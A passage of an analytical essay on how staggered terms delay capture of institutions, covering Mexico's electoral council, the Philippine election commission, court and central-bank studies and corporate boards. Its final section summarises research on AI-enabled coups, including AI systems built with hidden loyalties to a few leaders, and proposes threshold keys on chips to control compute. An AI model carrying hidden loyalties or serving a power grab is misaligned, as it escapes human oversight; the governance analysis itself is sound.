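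| April 2026 | 3: Arturo Chávez, Blanca Cruz, Frida Gómez | Votes of Morena and its allies | April 2035 |

Mexicans also elect a new Chamber every three years, so each Chamber fills one group of three or four seats. It never fills the six needed for a majority through scheduled vacancies alone. Two groups normally change during a president's six-year term.

Any two successive groups hold at least seven seats, so a government that takes office just before one group leaves can have a majority three years later. If terms were evenly spaced, it would have to wait at least 4.1 years. The two-thirds rule partly offsets this, because a party that wants to choose a majority without its opponents' help needs two thirds of the deputies present in two successive Chambers.

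The dates on which terms begin and end have also started to shift, because each term runs nine years from the appointment. The pandemic delayed the 2020 group's appointment from April to July, so its terms now end in July. The 2017 group left on 4 April 2026, but its successors' terms run from 22 April 2026 to 21 April 2035, according to SCJN (2026), a Supreme Court digest of the official gazette.

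### A lottery to break deadlocks

Before 2014, disagreements among deputies left seats vacant on the council of Mexico's previous electoral institute. Three of its nine councillors left in late 2010, and deputies took almost fourteen months to replace them. By the end of October 2013, only four councillors remained. The 2014 reform kept the two-thirds requirement but added a way to fill seats when deputies cannot agree.

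A five-person technical committee examines the applicants and lists five candidates for each vacant seat. The Chamber's political coordination board, on which the party leaders sit, names three of the committee's members, and the National Human Rights Commission names the other two. The board then tries to negotiate a slate that can win two thirds of the votes. If the board misses its deadline or the slate fails, the Chamber draws a name from each list by lot. If the Chamber also misses its deadline, the Supreme Court holds the draw in public.

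Mexico's lottery prevents the kind of stalemate that was possible over Hungary's prosecutor general. A party cannot keep the incumbent in office by refusing to agree on a successor, because the successor is then drawn at random.

But the lottery is only as neutral as the lists. Suppose four seats are open and three of the five names on every list favour the government. The government can then expect an average of 2.4 friendly councillors, with an 82% chance of at least two, so it has little reason to accept a negotiated slate with only one or two councillors it likes. If all five names on every list favour the government, the result is the same as if it had appointed the councillors itself.

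The Chamber first used the lottery in the early hours of 31 March 2023, after the parties had failed to agree on four replacements. Morena and its allies held more than half of the seats but fewer than two thirds. Vocero (2023) describes officials turning the urn ten times for each list of five. Cámara de Diputados (2023) declared the four winners elected until 3 April 2032.

The result seems mixed for the government. Palco Quintanarroense's *Histórica designación de la primera presidenta del INE y tres consejeros más* reports that applicants whom critics considered close to the government, including Bertha Alcalde Luján, lost in the draw. But Taddei, who won the presidency, came from a Sonora family with ties to Morena's movement, as Vocero notes. A single draw is not enough evidence to tell whether the lists favoured the government.

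### Who chose the majority

When Andrés Manuel López Obrador, Morena's founder, became president on 1 December 2018, earlier Chambers of Deputies had chosen all eleven councillors. The table groups the seats by how each councillor was selected.

| After the change in | Chosen before the 2018 victory | Cross-party vote since then | Lottery | Morena and allies alone | Vacant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
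| July 2020 | 7 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| April 2023 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| April 2026 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| October 2026 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The number of councillors chosen since López Obrador's 2018 victory rose from four to eight in April 2023, four years and four months after he took office. That date was predictable from the calendar in December 2018. No early departure or reform changed it, which makes Mexico one of the few cases where the actual delay matched the scheduled one.

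The count overstates Morena's influence. In 2020, almost 400 of the 500 deputies voted for the four new councillors, in a deal the opposition helped shape. The next four were chosen by lottery. By April 2026 the governing coalition had enough votes to choose alone, and it approved three names by 334 votes to 127, according to The Rio Times' *Mexico's Electoral Council Gets Three New Members* (2026). Of the 461 votes cast, 308 would have been enough.

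The coalition has three councillors whom it chose without the opposition, and would have four if it also picks the next president alone. If capture requires six such councillors, a majority, it has not happened. Four more seats open in July 2029, more than ten and a half years after López Obrador took office. Filling those scheduled vacancies would give the coalition its majority, provided that after the 2027 election it still commands two thirds of the deputies present.

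That standard is demanding. Councillors chosen by agreement or by lottery can still side with the government, so their votes are better evidence of their independence than how they were chosen.

### Votes before and after 2023

In April 2021, when seven of the eleven councillors had been appointed before Morena's victory, the council narrowly voted to bar two of the party's candidates for governor because they had not reported pre-campaign spending. For the rest of López Obrador's presidency, Morena's leaders attacked the council as partisan.

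The council made its most consequential decision after the 2023 lottery in August 2024, when it voted seven to four to apply a constitutional limit on seats to each party separately. Under that limit, a party's share of deputies may exceed its share of the vote by at most eight percentage points. Morena and its two smaller coalition partners had together won about 54% of the vote, and they received 364 of the 500 seats, or 73%. Applying the limit to the coalition as a whole would have left it with about 62%, short of two thirds.

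This decision gave the coalition two thirds of the Chamber, so it no longer needed the opposition or a lottery to fill the three council seats that opened in 2026. The decision is weak evidence of capture, however, because the constitution's wording refers to parties, the institute had counted this way in earlier elections, and the electoral tribunal upheld the result.

The change in the council was clearer in a closer vote in June 2025, just after Mexicans had elected judges, including the whole Supreme Court, for the first time. The council validated the Supreme Court election by six votes to five. The dissenters objected to polling stations with implausible turnout and to printed crib sheets listing which candidates to vote for. All three councillors from the 2017 group dissented, joined by Faz from 2020 and Castillo from 2023. The majority consisted of three councillors from the 2020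 group and three from the 2023 lottery.

The majority had six votes, the minimum needed, and three came from councillors chosen in the 2023 draw. If Ciro Murayama, Lorenzo Córdova and the other two councillors who left in 2023 had still been there, the vote might well have gone the other way. April 2023 is therefore the most plausible date for a shift in the government's favour. On this reading, the fixed terms still delayed the shift by more than four years, but a lottery determined which way the council moved when those terms ended.

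The three members replaced in 2026 were the most consistent dissenters. If their successors had voted with the majority in 2025, the result would have been nine to two. One successor, Chávez, advised Claudia Sheinbaum when she led a Mexico City borough and when she governed the city. Sheinbaum succeeded López Obrador as president in October 2024. Chávez had never worked in electoral administration, but he scored 99 out of 100 in the committee's examination, according to The Rio Times. The other two, Gómez and Cruz, came from state electoral institutes.

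Opposition deputies called the selection a farce and complained that the committee had settled the shortlists overnight. The timetable was tight. The Chamber published its call for applicants on 19 March, sixteen days before the old terms ended. The electoral tribunal (TEPJF) amended the call eight days later in *SUP-JDC-154/2026 y acumulado* (2026), and the Chamber voted on 21 April.

Many observers thought the government now controlled the institute. A press digest from IECM (2026), Mexico City's electoral institute, reports the view that the governing movement had secured control of it. The Rio Times goes further and claims that a clear majority of the council has documented professional ties to the coalition. However, its article gives evidence for only two of the eleven members, describing such a tie for Chávez and calling Taddei close to Morena.

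Votes since then have not divided neatly by year of appointment. Six councillors formed the majority on a complaint from Sheinbaum about a civic organisation that wanted to become a party and used her initials, CSP (INE, 2026). They included Chávez and Gómez, appointed in 2026, Espadas and Humphrey, appointed in 2020, and Montaño, appointed in 2023. *INE en turbulencia rumbo a la elección de 2027* (Canchola, 2026) reports that by September the council was openly split over changes to how it would organise voting in 2027, and that its chief administrator resigned on health grounds.

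Gómez (2026) reports in *Acaba plantón sin cambio en pluris y con amargo debate* that in early December the council left the rules on proportional seats unchanged and approved fines on parties. Sheinbaum was still criticising the institute, even though every councillor had taken office after her party's 2018 victory.

### Taddei's resignation and the plans to change the council

Taddei left after three and a half years of her nine-year term. The Rio Times' *Mexico's Election Chief to Resign on 26 Oct* (2026) says she stepped down over allegations about contracts and conflicts of interest, which she calls unproven.

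Taddei's departure mattered more than the loss of one of eleven votes because a 2024 law had allowed INE's president to fill senior administrative posts without the council's approval. El Financiero's *¿Cómo llegó Guadalupe Taddei al INE?* (2026) calls these powers "superpowers". As in Poland's Constitutional Tribunal, the head of the body can run much of it without a majority. The ten remaining councillors unanimously made Cruz provisional president. *Consejeros del INE privilegiaron la unanimidad para elegir al relevo de Taddei* (Zepeda, 2026) presents the choice as an attempt to return decisions to the full council.

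The coalition has 365 deputies and could elect a permanent successor on its own, but *Atorón para relevo en el INE empuja una definición por mayoría* (Arellano, 2026) describes a stalemate. The conservative National Action Party had sued in the electoral tribunal over the Chamber's delay in opening the process, while Morena blamed the lawsuit for the delay. Meganoticias' *Diputados perfilan periodo extraordinario para aprobar convocatoria de presidencia del INE* reports that the call for applicants could be delayed until January 2027 if the tribunal did not rule by 15 December.

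Four former presidents of Mexico's National Electoral Institute (INE) and its predecessor want the institute's next president to be someone all sides accept. *Urgen expresidentes del INE relevo y por consenso* (Gómez, 2026) reports that they presented a statement signed by 16 former council members and warned that a long provisional presidency would prolong the uncertainty with the 2027 election already under way. Deputies ruled out replacing the whole council.

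Morena has tried to replace the system before. In 2022 López Obrador proposed a new institute with seven councillors elected by voters, but the constitutional amendment failed to win the votes of two thirds of the deputies. In 2023 the Supreme Court struck down ordinary laws that would have cut the institute's staff and budget.

Sheinbaum presented another far-reaching amendment on 25 February 2026. The government lost the vote on 11 March, despite its nominal two-thirds majority, because some of its allies resisted. The timeline in *Del rechazo al aval* (2026) shows that a narrower plan had become law by 8 April, with cuts to local legislatures and to the salaries of senior electoral officials. The nine-year terms survived, as the appointments of 21 April show. Mexico's rotation has so far outlasted two presidents who wanted to remake the institute, mainly because neither had the votes for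 a constitutional amendment when they were needed.

### Seven commissioners and a six-year president

The Philippine Commission on Elections (Comelec) has a chairman and six commissioners. The president appoints them, and the Commission on Appointments, a panel of senators and representatives, must confirm them. Members serve a single seven-year term.

The Philippines' 1987 constitution staggered terms on the election commission by giving seven-year terms to three of the first seven members, five-year terms to two and three-year terms to the other two. Their successors all get seven-year terms. Three seats therefore opened in February 2022 and two in February 2025. Two more are due to open in February 2027, and the three seats from 2022 will open again in February 2029.

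Philippine presidents also serve a single six-year term. Each seat's term ends once every seven years, so a president misses a seat only if it opens in the one year of the cycle outside the presidency. The seats open in groups at least two years apart, so at most one group opens in that year. Depending on the dates, a president who completes the term therefore fills four, five or all seven seats, which is a majority in every case.

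Over a cycle of seven presidencies, four presidents would fill all seven seats through scheduled expiries, two would fill five and one would fill four, for an average of six. A president would wait between two and five years to appoint a majority, compared with three to four years if one seat became vacant each year. By the formula used for other bodies, a seven-member commission would need fourteen-year terms to guarantee that a president serving six years could not appoint a majority.

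Recent presidents have done at least as well as the schedule predicts.

| President | Took office | Fourth seat due to open | Fourth appointee in place | Appointees on the commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benigno Aquino III | June 2010 | February 2013 | Spring 2013 | 7 of 7 by 2015 |
| Rodrigo Duterte | June 2016 | February 2020 | Mid-2018, counting a chairman he promoted; otherwise late 2020 | 7 of 7 by March 2022 |
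| Ferdinand Marcos Jr. | June 2022 | February 2027 | February 2025 | 5 of 7 in February 2025 |

The cycle of terms was unfavorable to Marcos, with only four vacancies scheduled during his presidency, but he had more seats to fill because his predecessor's last appointments failed. In March 2022, two months before the election, Duterte filled three seats while Congress was in recess. Such appointments take effect immediately but lapse if the Commission on Appointments does not confirm them before Congress next adjourns. The Commission did not act, and they lapsed in June.

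Marcos therefore took office with three seats to fill. If the Commission on Appointments had confirmed Duterte's choices, those seats would have been occupied until 2029, and Marcos would have had to wait until February 2027 for his fourth appointee on the seven-member election commission. Instead, he had five appointees by February 2025. The last two terms from Duterte's presidency end in February 2027, when Marcos can fill the remaining seats with more than a year of his own term left.

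One of Marcos's choices was George Garcia, an election lawyer who had once represented him and whose appointment by Duterte had just lapsed. The ban on reappointment did not prevent this, because the Supreme Court had ruled in *Matibag v. Benipayo* (2002) that presidents could renew appointments that lapsed without a decision by the Commission on Appointments.

A president's side can lose an election even when that president appointed the entire election commission. Aquino had appointed all seven members who ran the 2016 election, and his preferred successor, Mar Roxas, lost to Duterte. Members may be loyal to the law, or may see little reason to serve a president who is about to leave. But rotation doesn't explain their independence in this case, because by then no member had been appointed by another president.

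### Three rulings that keep the calendar in place

The Philippine Supreme Court explained how the rotation was meant to work in *Republic v. Imperial* (1955). Comelec then had three members with nine-year terms, and its first members were to serve nine, six and three years, so that one seat would open every three years. A lawsuit challenged the right of Chairman Domingo Imperial and Commissioner Rodrigo Perez to remain in office. Several members had taken office late or left early, and there was disagreement about when each member's term ended.

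The judges decided that a rotation works only if the first terms all start on the same date, regardless of when members take office, and anyone who fills an early vacancy serves only the rest of the predecessor's term. Otherwise, the intervals between vacancies become irregular.

The court counted all three original terms from 21 June 1941, when the law organising the commission took effect, so they ended in June 1950, June 1947 and June 1944. The nine-year terms that followed the first two ran until June 1959 for Imperial and June 1956 for Perez, so both could stay in office.

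The court believed that this would stop a four-year administration from appointing more than one regular commissioner. That is true for most dates, but a president in office from December 1949 to December 1953 would have had two scheduled vacancies to fill, in June 1950 and June 1953. The old design was still much stronger than the present one because a commissioner's term lasted more than twice as long as a presidency.

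In *Gaminde v. Commission on Audit* (2000), the Philippine Supreme Court applied the common starting date to the commissions under the 1987 constitution. Thelma Gaminde had joined the Civil Service Commission, whose three members follow the same kind of rotation, in June 1993. Her appointment papers gave 2 February 1999 as the end of her term. The president's legal counsel told her that it ended on 2 February 2000, and she stayed. State auditors then disallowed her salary for the extra year.

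The court ruled that the first terms had all begun on 2 February 1987, the day voters ratified the constitution, although members took office later, on various dates. Gaminde's seat therefore had a five-year first term, to February 1992, followed by a seven-year term, to February 1999. This matched the end date in her papers and meant that the counsel had been wrong. She kept the salary because she had done the work in good faith.

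Under this rule, a late appointment shortens the new member's service but does not change when the term ends. Duterte did not fill one of the seats that opened in February 2020 until that November, but the term still ends in February 2027. In Mexico, the term runs from the appointment, so the four councillors whose appointments were delayed in 2020 got their full nine years, and their terms end correspondingly later.

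The third case, *Funa v. Commission on Audit* (2012), concerned promotions. Reynaldo Villar joined the audit commission in February 2004 for a term ending in February 2011. When the chairman's term ended in February 2008, President Gloria Macapagal Arroyo made Villar chairman for the three years he had left. Villar later argued that he was entitled to seven years as chairman.

The court held that the promotion was void from the start. The chairman's seat had opened because a term had expired, so any new appointee had to receive a full seven years. Villar had already served four years, so a full term would have brought his total to eleven, above the constitutional limit of seven. A member may become chairman only if the total stays within that limit, which in practice means filling a seat that someone has left early.

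Sheriff Abas, whom Duterte promoted to Comelec chairman, met that test. He had joined as a commissioner in 2015, and the previous chairman resigned in October 2017. Both seats had terms ending in February 2022, so the promotion did not extend his seven-year term.

*Funa* also prevents a president from shortening terms. When a term expires, the president must appoint the next commissioner for a full seven years, and when a commissioner leaves early, the president must appoint the successor for all of the remaining term. Otherwise, a president could appoint someone for one year and reopen the seat at a convenient moment.

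### What happens if every replacement gets seven years

The appointments of 2018 show how quickly the rotation would collapse without the rule that a replacement serves only the rest of the predecessor's term. Duterte filled four seats that year. Two had opened on schedule in February, while the chairman's post and the commissioner's seat that Abas left to take it had become vacant early. Under the rule, the holders of those two early vacancies had to leave in February 2022.

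Suppose instead that all four had received seven years from their appointment, and that nobody else left early.

| Year | Seats opening when replacements serve the remainder | Seats opening when replacements get seven years |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 3 | 1 |
| 2025 | 2 | 4 |
| 2027 | 2 | 2 |
| 2029 | 3 | 1 |
| 2032 | 2 | 4 |

After a single resignation and the promotion that followed, four of the seven terms would end within a few months of each other. A government that took office just before then could appoint a majority almost at once, whereas the actual calendar guarantees a two-year wait. The four terms would end together again every seven years unless later departures happened to spread them out.

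A president could also create the cluster deliberately. If Duterte's appointees had all resigned in early 2022, he could have given seven successors terms to 2029, and Marcos would have had no scheduled vacancy to fill during his presidency. Péter Polt's resignation as Hungary's prosecutor general worked this way. The tactic gains no time if replacements serve only the rest of the original term.

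Mexico follows the Philippine rule only for vacancies in the first six years of a term. Under the 2017 text of Cámara de Diputados' *Constitución Política de los Estados Unidos Mexicanos*, a replacement in that period serves the remainder of the term, but someone who fills a vacancy in the last three years begins a new one. Taddei left in her fourth year, so under this provision her successor would serve until April 2032.

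The four councillors appointed in 2020 entered the last three years of their terms in July 2026. If they all resigned before the 2027 election, the present Chamber, rather than the one sitting in July 2029, could fill their seats for new nine-year terms. With the three councillors the Chamber chose in April 2026, those appointments would give the coalition seven of the eleven seats, with terms ending between April 2035 and 2036. In December, opposition politicians were already demanding that one of the four, Espadas, resign over a remark about a senator, Lilly Téllez. If he did, the coalition they oppose could choose a successor to serve until about 2036.

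## What studies of many courts, central banks and companies have found

The countries described so far attracted attention because governments fought over their institutions, so they are a poor guide to how often fixed terms hold. Researchers have also studied broader evidence, including the careers of thousands of Latin American judges, central bank records since 1950 and hostile bids for American companies. Most of them measured how long officeholders stay, but Devins and Lewis, who studied US commissions, measured how long a new president waits for a majority.

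### Which protections go with independent courts

James Melton and Tom Ginsburg (2014) asked whether protections written into constitutions make courts more independent in practice. They compared six: a declaration that judges are independent, life tenure, rules for choosing judges, a demanding procedure for removing them, limited grounds for removal, and protected salaries. They measured actual independence with a statistical estimate that combines several existing ratings of each country's courts.

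Only the rules on choosing and removing judges were associated with more independent courts, and they worked in combination. This is plausible, since a rule that stops one party from picking all the judges does little to protect a court if that party can dismiss the ones it dislikes. Life tenure made no difference on its own. The link between the selection and removal rules and independence was strongest in authoritarian regimes and in countries where other institutions check the executive.

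The study's main weakness is its measure of actual independence. It relies on observers' ratings, and observers who know that a constitution protects judges may rate that country's courts more generously. The study supports protection from removal but provides no evidence about staggered terms, which were not among the six protections.

### Majorities that left in a single year

Latin America has the longest record of conflict over judges' terms. In *Los legados de la inestabilidad judicial en América Latina*, Pérez-Liñán and Castagnola (2017) followed more than 3,000 high court judges in 18 countries from 1900 to 2010. For each supreme court, they counted the years in which a majority of the judges left, using the United States for comparison.

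| Supreme court | Years in which a majority left, 1900–2010 | Average chance of a judge leaving in a given year |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0 | 6% |
| Brazil | 0 | 9% |
| Costa Rica | 3 | 9% |
| Bolivia | 22 | 24% |
| Honduras | 23 | 24% |
| El Salvador | 26 | 24% |

These counts overstate political interference because they include judges who left on schedule. Until 2001, Honduran justices served four-year terms that coincided with the president's. If that rule had applied throughout the century, terms expiring together could alone explain most of the 23 departures. *Judicial Reshuffles and Women Justices in Latin America* (Arana Araya, Hughes and Pérez-Liñán, 2020) uses a stricter definition, counting a reshuffle only when a majority of justices are forced out.

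Pérez-Liñán and Castagnola's statistical model is more informative than the raw counts because it adjusts for terms that were about to end and for lasting differences between countries. After those adjustments, the odds of a judge leaving still rose by about a third in the two years after a new administration took office. The odds were almost halved for judges whom the sitting administration had appointed. New presidents in the region therefore tended to get seats to fill sooner than they would have from expiring terms alone.

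Past purges also made new ones more likely. In countries where judges had left at a high rate over the previous two decades, the model predicts that a new president will replace about a quarter of the court in a year. Pérez-Liñán and Castagnola suggest that each purge leaves a more partisan court, which gives the next government a stronger motive to purge it again. Poland's two recent changes of government fit this pattern.

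Castagnola and Pérez-Liñán have since extended the data to 2021 and to 3,994 judges. Their 2026 article compares judges' departures in years with and without reforms to the constitutional rules on courts. A judge had a 15% chance of leaving in a year without a reform, 21% in a year with a reform that strengthened the court, and 28% in a year with one that weakened it. On a nine-member court, that means about 1.4, 1.9 and 2.5 departures a year. If a reform weakened the court in three respects at once, the chance was 43%, or almost four judges out of nine.

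The Dominican Republic's 1963 constitution guaranteed judges' tenure, but only after the national assembly had purged the existing bench. President Juan Bosch appointed a new court that April, and the military removed that court after a coup in September. Of the 54 reforms in the data that strengthened courts, 19 also contained provisions that weakened them.

In the 2026 study, judges left more often where the constitution fixed the number of seats. A government that cannot add seats may put more pressure on sitting judges to leave. Judges with life tenure left less often, although the theory behind the study suggests that life tenure should provoke attacks, because a government facing a hostile court for life has more reason to break the rules than one that can wait. The comparison is not quite fair to fixed terms, because the 2026 model, unlike the 2017 one, does not separate judges whose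 terms had ended from others who left.

### Governors who leave before their terms end

Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti (1992) compared central banks in up to 72 countries between 1950 and 1989. They scored each bank's legal independence, partly on the length of its governor's term, and counted how often governors changed. Industrial countries whose central banks had more legal independence tended to have lower inflation. Developing countries showed no such link, but those that changed governors more often tended to have higher inflation. Argentina changed governors most often, about every thirteen months.

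Many economists then used turnover to measure how independent a central bank was in practice. But governors can also lose their jobs because of inflation. Dreher, de Haan and Sturm, in *Does High Inflation Cause Central Bankers to Lose their Job?*, found this in data on 137 countries from 1970 to 2004 and concluded that turnover is a poor indicator of independence. Turnover counts include governors dismissed for failing to control prices as well as those dismissed for controlling them too strictly.

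*When is a central bank governor replaced?* (Dreher, Sturm and de Haan, 2010), a later paper by the same three economists, studied governors who left before their legal terms ended. It found that the risk of an early exit rose with elections, with political and regime instability, and with the amount of private credit relative to the size of the economy. The risk also rose with the share of the term that had already passed. An exit near the end of a term brings the government's next appointment forward only a little, as when Adriana Kugler left the Federal Reserve less than six months early. The number of early exits is therefore a poor measure of how much they shorten the delay that fixed terms create.

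The best data for more recent years come from the International Monetary Fund. In *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence*, Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026) examined 132 changes of governor in 28 economies between 2000 and 2024. They read press reports on each doubtful case to judge whether the old governor left, or the new one was appointed, for political reasons. They classified 50 of the changes (38%) as political.

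Almost half of the changes in central bank leadership in emerging markets were political, compared with 5 out of 39 in advanced economies. In four countries at least three quarters of the changes were political, while eleven countries had no political changes. A central bank's legal independence had almost no relation to how often changes in its leadership were political.

Governors who left in political changes had served 3.4 years on average, and the others 6.1. Part of that gap comes from the method, because early removal was one of the signs that led Bolhuis and colleagues to look for a political motive. The 38% also covers more than governors forced out early. It includes India's Raghuram Rajan, who completed a three-year term in 2016 but did not get the two-year extension that his recent predecessors had received. A longer non-renewable term would have protected him better than rules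 against early removal.

Governments may also respond to stronger legal protection for officials by appointing more political allies. *(In)dependent Central Banks* (Ioannidou, Lambert and colleagues, 2025) classified appointments since the 1980s using biographies, press coverage and expert opinions. It found that political appointments became more common, particularly after reforms meant to insulate central banks from politics. One explanation is that a governor whom nobody can dismiss is more valuable to the government that appoints them. But governments that planned to appoint allies may also have agreed to such reforms more readily, and the two explanations are hard to separate using the data.

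Legal protection of central banks has kept growing. Eijffinger and de Haan (2026), in *Central bank independence*, cite a count in which reforms after 2016 increased it in 35 cases and reduced it in 7. The reductions may be linked to populism. *Populism and central bank independence*, from SUERF, a European network of researchers on money and finance, links rising populism within a country to weaker legal independence, but not to more dismissals of governors. This may be because a government that can change the law does not need to dismiss governors.

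### Terms, or the politics around them?

In all these comparisons, the effect of term rules is hard to separate from that of other protections. A country where governments let judges finish their terms probably also has a free press, strong opposition parties and politicians who expect to lose office some day. Any of these could protect its courts without long or staggered terms. If so, copying its term rules into another country's constitution would achieve little.

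According to Castagnola and Pérez-Liñán, Argentine governments forced out a majority of the country's supreme court justices seven times between 1947 and 1983, while no American government has done so since 1900. Term length cannot explain the difference, because both constitutions give the justices life tenure.

Constitutional reform and purges of judges may both result from the same crisis. *Judicial Instability and Endogenous Constitutional Change* (2014) used a two-stage model to help separate the effect of reform from that of the crisis, with data on 18 Latin American countries from 1904 to 2010. It found that constitutional change still increased the turnover of judges. This is good evidence that courts are at risk during reforms, but it does not measure the delay that longer or better-staggered terms would provide.

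The most convincing test compares seats on the same body, under the same government, whose terms end at different times. Something close to this happened on Poland's Monetary Policy Council in 2016, when the new majority replaced every member except Jerzy Osiatyński. He faced the same politics as his colleagues, so the obvious explanation is that his term ended later. But this test works only where the government respects terms, so it cannot show what makes a government do so.

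### Staggered boards and hostile bids

American companies allow closer comparisons than countries do, because many operate under the same laws and courts. A staggered board usually has three groups of directors with three-year terms, and shareholders elect one group each year. A hostile bidder, who wants to buy the company against the directors' wishes, has to win two annual elections to gain a majority. That takes at least a year, and up to two if the bidder has just missed a meeting.

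The bidder needs the directors' agreement because, without it, a defence known as the poison pill makes buying more than a certain share of the company ruinously expensive.

Lucian Bebchuk, John Coates and Guhan Subramanian (2002) studied hostile bids between 1996 and 2000. They singled out "effective staggered boards", which shareholders could not get around by dismissing directors without cause or adding seats.

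| Outcome of the bid | Effective staggered board | Other boards |
|---|---|---|
| Company stayed independent | 61% | 34% |
| First bidder bought it | 14% | 34% |
| Another buyer bought it | 25% | 32% |

No bidder in the sample defeated an effective staggered board by winning two elections. The delay alone apparently defeated many bids, since a bidder has to keep its financing in place for more than a year while share prices change. The comparison with politics is limited because a government pays nothing to wait for vacancies and governs in the meantime.

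The figures may also understate the effect, because bidders presumably avoided the best-defended companies and approached easier targets. They may overstate it if companies whose directors were determined to resist were more likely to have staggered boards.

Critics mostly accept that staggered boards delay bidders but question whether the delay does any harm. Bebchuk and his colleagues estimated that effective staggered boards cost the shareholders of target companies 8 to 10% in returns. Thomas Bates, David Becher and Michael Lemmon (2008) studied takeover bids more broadly and found that companies with staggered boards were somewhat less likely to receive a bid, but that their shareholders gained about as much from a bid as those of other companies.

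Research on how staggered boards affect company value has run into the same difficulty as research on courts. Earlier studies found that companies with staggered boards were worth less than others. Martijn Cremers, Lubomir Litov and Simone Sepe (2017) followed the same companies over time and found that their value tended to rise after they adopted staggered boards. Yakov Amihud, Markus Schmid and Steven Davidoff Solomon (2018) then found no reliable effect in either direction. Cross-country studies of courts deserve even more caution, because they cover only a few dozen courts, while researchers with data on thousands of companies still disagree.

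### Airgas and the meaning of a year

In February 2010 Air Products, an industrial gas company, made a public bid for its competitor Airgas, whose nine directors served staggered three-year terms. Air Products won all three seats up for election at the annual meeting that September. A narrow majority of votes cast also approved its proposal to hold the next annual meeting in January 2011. If Air Products had won three more seats then, it would have gained a majority of the board about eight months early.

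In *Airgas v. Air Products*, a lower court allowed a proposal to move Airgas's annual meeting to January 2011. The company's charter said only that directors served until the annual meeting in the third year after their election, and January 2011 was in the third year. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed that decision in November 2010. It found the wording ambiguous and relied on the common understanding that such directors serve three years. The court held that cutting their terms short by moving the meeting amounted to removing them. The charter required the votes of 67% of all shares to remove directors, and the proposal had received less than half.

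The bidder had kept the length of the terms but changed the event that ended them. In Poland in 2015, PiS tried to change when terms started, with an amendment that would have made a judge's term begin with an oath that the president could postpone. A term that starts and ends on calendar dates is harder to manipulate than one tied to a meeting or a ceremony.

The three directors whom Air Products had nominated did not help it much. After getting their own outside advice, they agreed with the rest of the Airgas board that the final offer of $70 a share was too low. In February 2011, a court let Airgas keep its poison pill, and Air Products gave up. In 2015, Airgas agreed to sell itself to another company for $143 a share.

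### Replaying the US Supreme Court

Simulations avoid the problem of comparing different countries by changing the length of terms in one country while keeping its history the same. In *Designing Supreme Court Term Limits*, Adam Chilton, Daniel Epps, Kyle Rozema and Maya Sen simulated how the US Supreme Court would have looked if various proposals for limited terms had always applied. The actual court was extremely unbalanced ideologically for about 60% of the time since Franklin Roosevelt tried to enlarge it in 1937. Term limits would have cut that time by almost half.

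The imbalance would not have disappeared, partly because one party sometimes wins several presidential elections in a row. The simulations also use the actual election results, though candidates who knew that two seats would open in every term might have campaigned differently. A hostile Senate might also have refused to confirm anyone. Chilton and his colleagues therefore treat Senate deadlock, like early departures, as something a proposal has to plan for in advance.

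Even when everyone follows the schedule, deaths and resignations can shorten the eight-year delay that eighteen-year terms would otherwise guarantee. Suppose each justice has a 1% chance of dying or resigning in any year. In the fastest case, a president's party that started with no allies on the court has filled four seats after six years, leaving five opponents whose terms have not ended. There is a 26% chance that at least one of those five has died or resigned by then, which would give the party its majority two years sooner.

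The rules for the transition can matter even more. If the nine sitting justices kept life tenure and each successor served eighteen years from appointment, any clustering in the sitting justices' deaths and retirements would carry over to later vacancies. The change could also take decades, since Amy Coney Barrett will not turn 80 until 2052. Requiring the longest-serving justice to leave every two years would complete the rotation in sixteen years, but the sitting justices would lose the life tenure they were promised.

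A third approach would keep the sitting justices and add a new one every two years, so the court would grow for a time. This could work like any other enlargement of the court, even though it looks gentle. A president who started with four allies out of nine would have a majority in two years if the first new seat opened on the president's first day and nobody left.

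## How shared keys work, and proposals to use them for AI compute

Courts and commissions depend on other officials to carry out their decisions. In 2016, for example, Poland's government escaped the Constitutional Tribunal's rulings by declining to publish them. Some AI researchers have proposed a body to oversee the largest computing clusters. It would depend less on officials because the chips would enforce its decisions. Each member would hold one of several cryptographic keys, and the chips would not start a large job until enough keyholders had signed for it.

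### Why divide control of a cluster

The case for dividing control starts from what a small group could do with very capable AI. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers systems that surpass top human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. It points out that even dictators now rely on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse orders. An AI workforce could instead be loyal to only a few leaders. Someone could also build hidden loyalties into systems that others then trust, or restrict the most dangerous capabilities to a small group.

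Davidson and colleagues think the most likely plotters are the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, including those in established democracies. Transferring a cluster from a company to the government in office would therefore only change who could misuse it.

Their remedies are mostly ordinary: rules against misuse, audits for secret loyalties, access for several stakeholders, and governments that buy AI from more than one supplier. A shared key would go further, because leaders could not drop it as easily as they could drop a policy. Chips are a practical place to put one. Anyone who obtains a finished model can copy it, but training a leading model with current techniques takes many chips with very fast connections between them, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains.

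### Splitting a key among several people

A cryptographic key is a very large secret number. Cryptographers can split it into *n* shares so that any *k* shares are enough to use the key, while *k* − 1 shares reveal nothing about it. The threshold is *k* out of *n*. Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979.

In a small example with a threshold of 2 out of 3, the secret is 7 and all sums wrap round at 11, as hours do at 12 on a clock, so 11 becomes 0. A random step, say 3, hides the secret. Ana's share is the secret plus one step, which is 10. Ben's is the secret plus two steps, 13, which wraps to 2. Chloe's is the secret plus three steps, 16, which wraps to 5.

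Ana and Ben can find the step by subtracting 10 from 2, which gives −8, or 3 after wrapping. Subtracting the step from Ana's 10 gives the secret, 7. The other two pairs can also find the secret. Ana learns nothing about the secret from her share alone, because her 10 could be 9 plus a step of 1, 8 plus a step of 2, and so on. Each of the eleven possible secrets fits her share with exactly one step, so they all remain equally likely. A threshold of *k* works the same way with *k* − 1 random numbers instead of one.

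Whoever rebuilds the key then knows all of it. Threshold signatures avoid this problem. In the version *FedPoP* (2025) describes, holders sign with their own shares, and any large enough group can combine the results into one signature. A single public key is enough to check that signature, so a chip would not need to store the keyholders' identities.

Citizens also could not tell from the signature which of a public body's keyholders had approved a training run. Chips could check for *k* separate signatures instead, but every chip's list of accepted keys would then need updating whenever a keyholder changed.

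### Replacing a keyholder

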